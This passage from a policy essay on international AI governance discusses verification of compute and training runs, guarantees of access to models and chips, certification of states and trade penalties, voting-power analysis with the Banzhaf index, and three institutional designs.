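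Governments and companies will resist these requirements if they expose secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal them. In a dispute, the developer would have to produce work that matched the codes. So far the device is only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at secure areas built into AI chips, which could in principle prove facts about a model without disclosing the model.

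The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| **Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying** | Usable now with little preparation; results depend on how loyal or frightened the staff are |
| **Satellite images** | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| **Records of new chips** | Technically feasible now, if the few suppliers and their governments cooperate |
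| **Joint monitoring of gates** | Less than two years |
| **Rerunning declared training** | Possible in principle; researchers still have to rule out faked logs |
| **Sensors on power cables** | Works in a small laboratory test |
| **Devices that record network traffic** | Designs only |
| **Proof from secure areas on chips** | Basic features on sale; needs research before rivals could trust it |

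Baker and colleagues recommend using several independent verification methods at once, because an employee may still expose cheating that a sensor misses. American and Chinese researchers now work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) want both countries to help develop the methods, which makes sense because neither will trust a sensor that the other built alone.

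Until the newer verification methods work, the parties could choose rules that the older ones can check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1963. Early that year, their positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections, with Moscow offering three a year and Washington wanting seven. That summer they gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest, which each could detect from afar. An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations in a hundred days would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents, far too many to hide in an ordinary building.

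### Guaranteed access to models and chips

In theory, common standards could help governments with no enforceable promise of access to American frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that countries might obtain more advanced AI if an international body helped them meet safety standards. But meeting those standards would not oblige anyone to sell these countries advanced AI.

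A real guarantee would state what customers keep, for how long, and who decides what counts as an emergency. The United States might promise 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model that an ally's hospitals and banks already used, unless an agreed panel confirmed an emergency within a week. Under that rule, a panel would have had to review the order of 12 June 2026 by 19 June, whereas the Commerce Department kept the main restrictions until 30 June. The guarantee would most obviously fail if the United States declared an emergency and ignored the panel.

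A reserve would protect customers better than a promise of continued supply. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that have obeyed the rules on nuclear material but lose their supply for political reasons. A neutral country could similarly hold a sealed copy of an AI model's weights, with enough chips to run it, and unseal the copy only if supply stopped. However, a copy abroad would give thieves another target, and it would be out of date within months unless the developer kept replacing it. No frontier developer is likely to agree without a large payment and its government's permission.

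Access to chips is easier to guarantee than access to hosted models because a buyer can take delivery of chips. That advantage would shrink if verification relied on controls inside the chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require chips to be powered off wherever inspectors could not verify their use, and would let an executive council disable them remotely. If one government held that power, it could shut down an ally's data centre as quickly as an export order can cut off a hosted model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. Middle powers should insist on this before accepting the controls.

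### Certifying states and punishing breaches

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers the most detailed plan for a penalty. An international AI organisation would certify states, not companies, after checking that they had adopted the minimum standards in law and were enforcing them. Among other things, a state might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.

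Certified states would then ban imports of products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state, so a state would need to stay certified to keep its customers there. They could also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified states. The organisation could inspect companies for governments that asked, so a country like Sierra Leone would not have to fund its own frontier AI regulator.

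Similar schemes work in other fields. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country fails to meet international standards for supervising them. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, publishes lists of states with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that after the task force put a country on its "grey list", capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of the country's GDP.

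When states try to punish another state together, some usually free ride. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues would make the import ban a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with a state under the ban would lose its own certificate. This strengthens the scheme as long as the large markets stay in it. If one leaves, the others must either give up trade with it or abandon the rule, and the scheme could quickly collapse.

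AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. If China had no certificate, Europe would have to decide whether Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen were legal. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The ban would be most practical for AI services and for products that contain a model, because the seller can name the model's supplier.

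The United States is the greater difficulty. If it stayed out, certified states would have to ban American AI, which would hurt their own hospitals and programmers first, so nobody would believe the threat. In practice the full penalty would fall on small states, much as grey lists do. A milder penalty might work against a large state. Members could stop recognising its certificates, so that its developers had to take a separate test in every market. That would delay American companies and raise their costs without depriving anyone of their models.

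An AI agreement would also need a body to decide whether a member has breached it. The World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses a case can now stall the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. An AI agreement would need a way to fill vacancies without letting any single member block appointments.

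### Why voting rules matter

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In the European Economic Community of 1958, Luxembourg had one of 17 votes, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. It is based on every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

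Suppose that five members of an AI council have 45, 20, 15, 10 and 10 votes. If a proposal needs 60 votes, the largest member has a veto, because the other four have only 55 between them. A member's vote is decisive when a winning combination would lose without it. The largest member is decisive in all 13 winning combinations, which gives it 13 of the 21 decisive votes, or 62%. If a proposal needs only 51 votes, the largest member loses its veto, because the other four can win together, but its share of the decisive votes rises slightly, to 14 of 22, or 64%.

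| Votes | Share of decisive votes, 60 needed | 51 needed | 51 needed, from at least three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **45** | 62% | 64% | 38% |
| **20** | 14% | 9% | 15% |
| **15** | 14% | 9% | 15% |
| **10** | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| **10** | 5% | 9% | 15% |

If 51 votes are enough to pass a proposal, the largest member loses its veto but keeps its influence, because it can win with any one partner, while the other four can defeat it only by all agreeing. The two middle-sized members lose from the change. A better remedy is to require a minimum number of members as well as votes. If at least three members must support a proposal, the largest member's share of voting power falls to 38%. The EU has a similar rule: most laws need support from at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

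The index treats every combination as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. It also does not account for the option of leaving. A frontier power that kept losing votes might leave and take its developers with it, so keeping it as a member may require giving it some extra weight. Trager and colleagues mention another way to give such powers more influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the states currently most advanced in nuclear technology, so a country that catches up gains a seat.

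### Three designs

Governments could combine these parts in at least three ways. A small group could write the rules and admit others later. Separate bodies could each handle one function, such as science, testing or incidents. Or regions could keep their own rules and recognise each other's certificates.

| | Small core, open to later members | Separate bodies for separate functions | Regional rules with mutual recognition |
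|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fast to start, since few must agree | Fast where a body exists, slow to connect them | Uses existing laws, but trust takes years |
| **Coverage** | Most frontier training if the United States and China join, very little if neither does | Wide, with gaps between the bodies | Products sold in member regions, but not training elsewhere |
| **Enforceability** | Strong if the core controls chips or a large market | Weak, because most bodies can only advise | Moderate, since each region can close its own market |
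| **Fairness** | Poor at first | Open to all in principle, but costly to attend | Good for regions with capable regulators, poor for the rest |

If a small core of states founds the arrangement, those that join later must accept rules they did not write, and the founders have little reason to share control once the rules suit them. Some states may refuse to join on those terms, as India has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To address this, the founders could publish the conditions for entry at the start, give new members full votes, and set a date at which every rule lapses unless the enlarged membership renews it. Trager and colleagues argue that a core can also encourage a wider agreement, since states that obstruct the wider talks know the core will go ahead without them. That is a good reason to begin small, but only if the founders commit to these measures before they know who will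 want to join.

With separate bodies, nobody is responsible for the whole system. A testing body might leave a model's certificate in place for months while an incident body collected reports of harm the model had done. Fixed links between the bodies would help. A serious incident report could automatically trigger a new test, and a failed test could suspend recognition. Separation also protects the bodies from each other. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel but could not stop it. If the panel had been a department of a larger body, the United States might have cut off its funding by withholding money from the larger body.

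Regional rules give developers a reason to get certified wherever the test is easiest and then sell everywhere. United Nations University compares them to merchants who landed their goods a few miles along the coast to avoid the king's tax. Defenders of regional rules reply that different methods can produce equally good results. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 documents from Asian and Pacific, African and G20 bodies, and found the same ten priorities in all four forums. To reduce bias, for instance, the EU relies on legal duties, while Southeast Asian governments prefer voluntary standards and notices to users.

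But these documents record only what governments intend, and shared priorities are poor evidence that their AI systems are equally safe. It would be better to let each region choose its own methods and then compare the results. Regions would accept one another's certificates only for models that passed a common set of tests. Each region's inspectors would check the others' laboratories, and any region could suspend a certificate if it found a fault. Japan and the EU could try this with a single product, such as software that reads medical scans, before accepting each other's certificates for frontier models.
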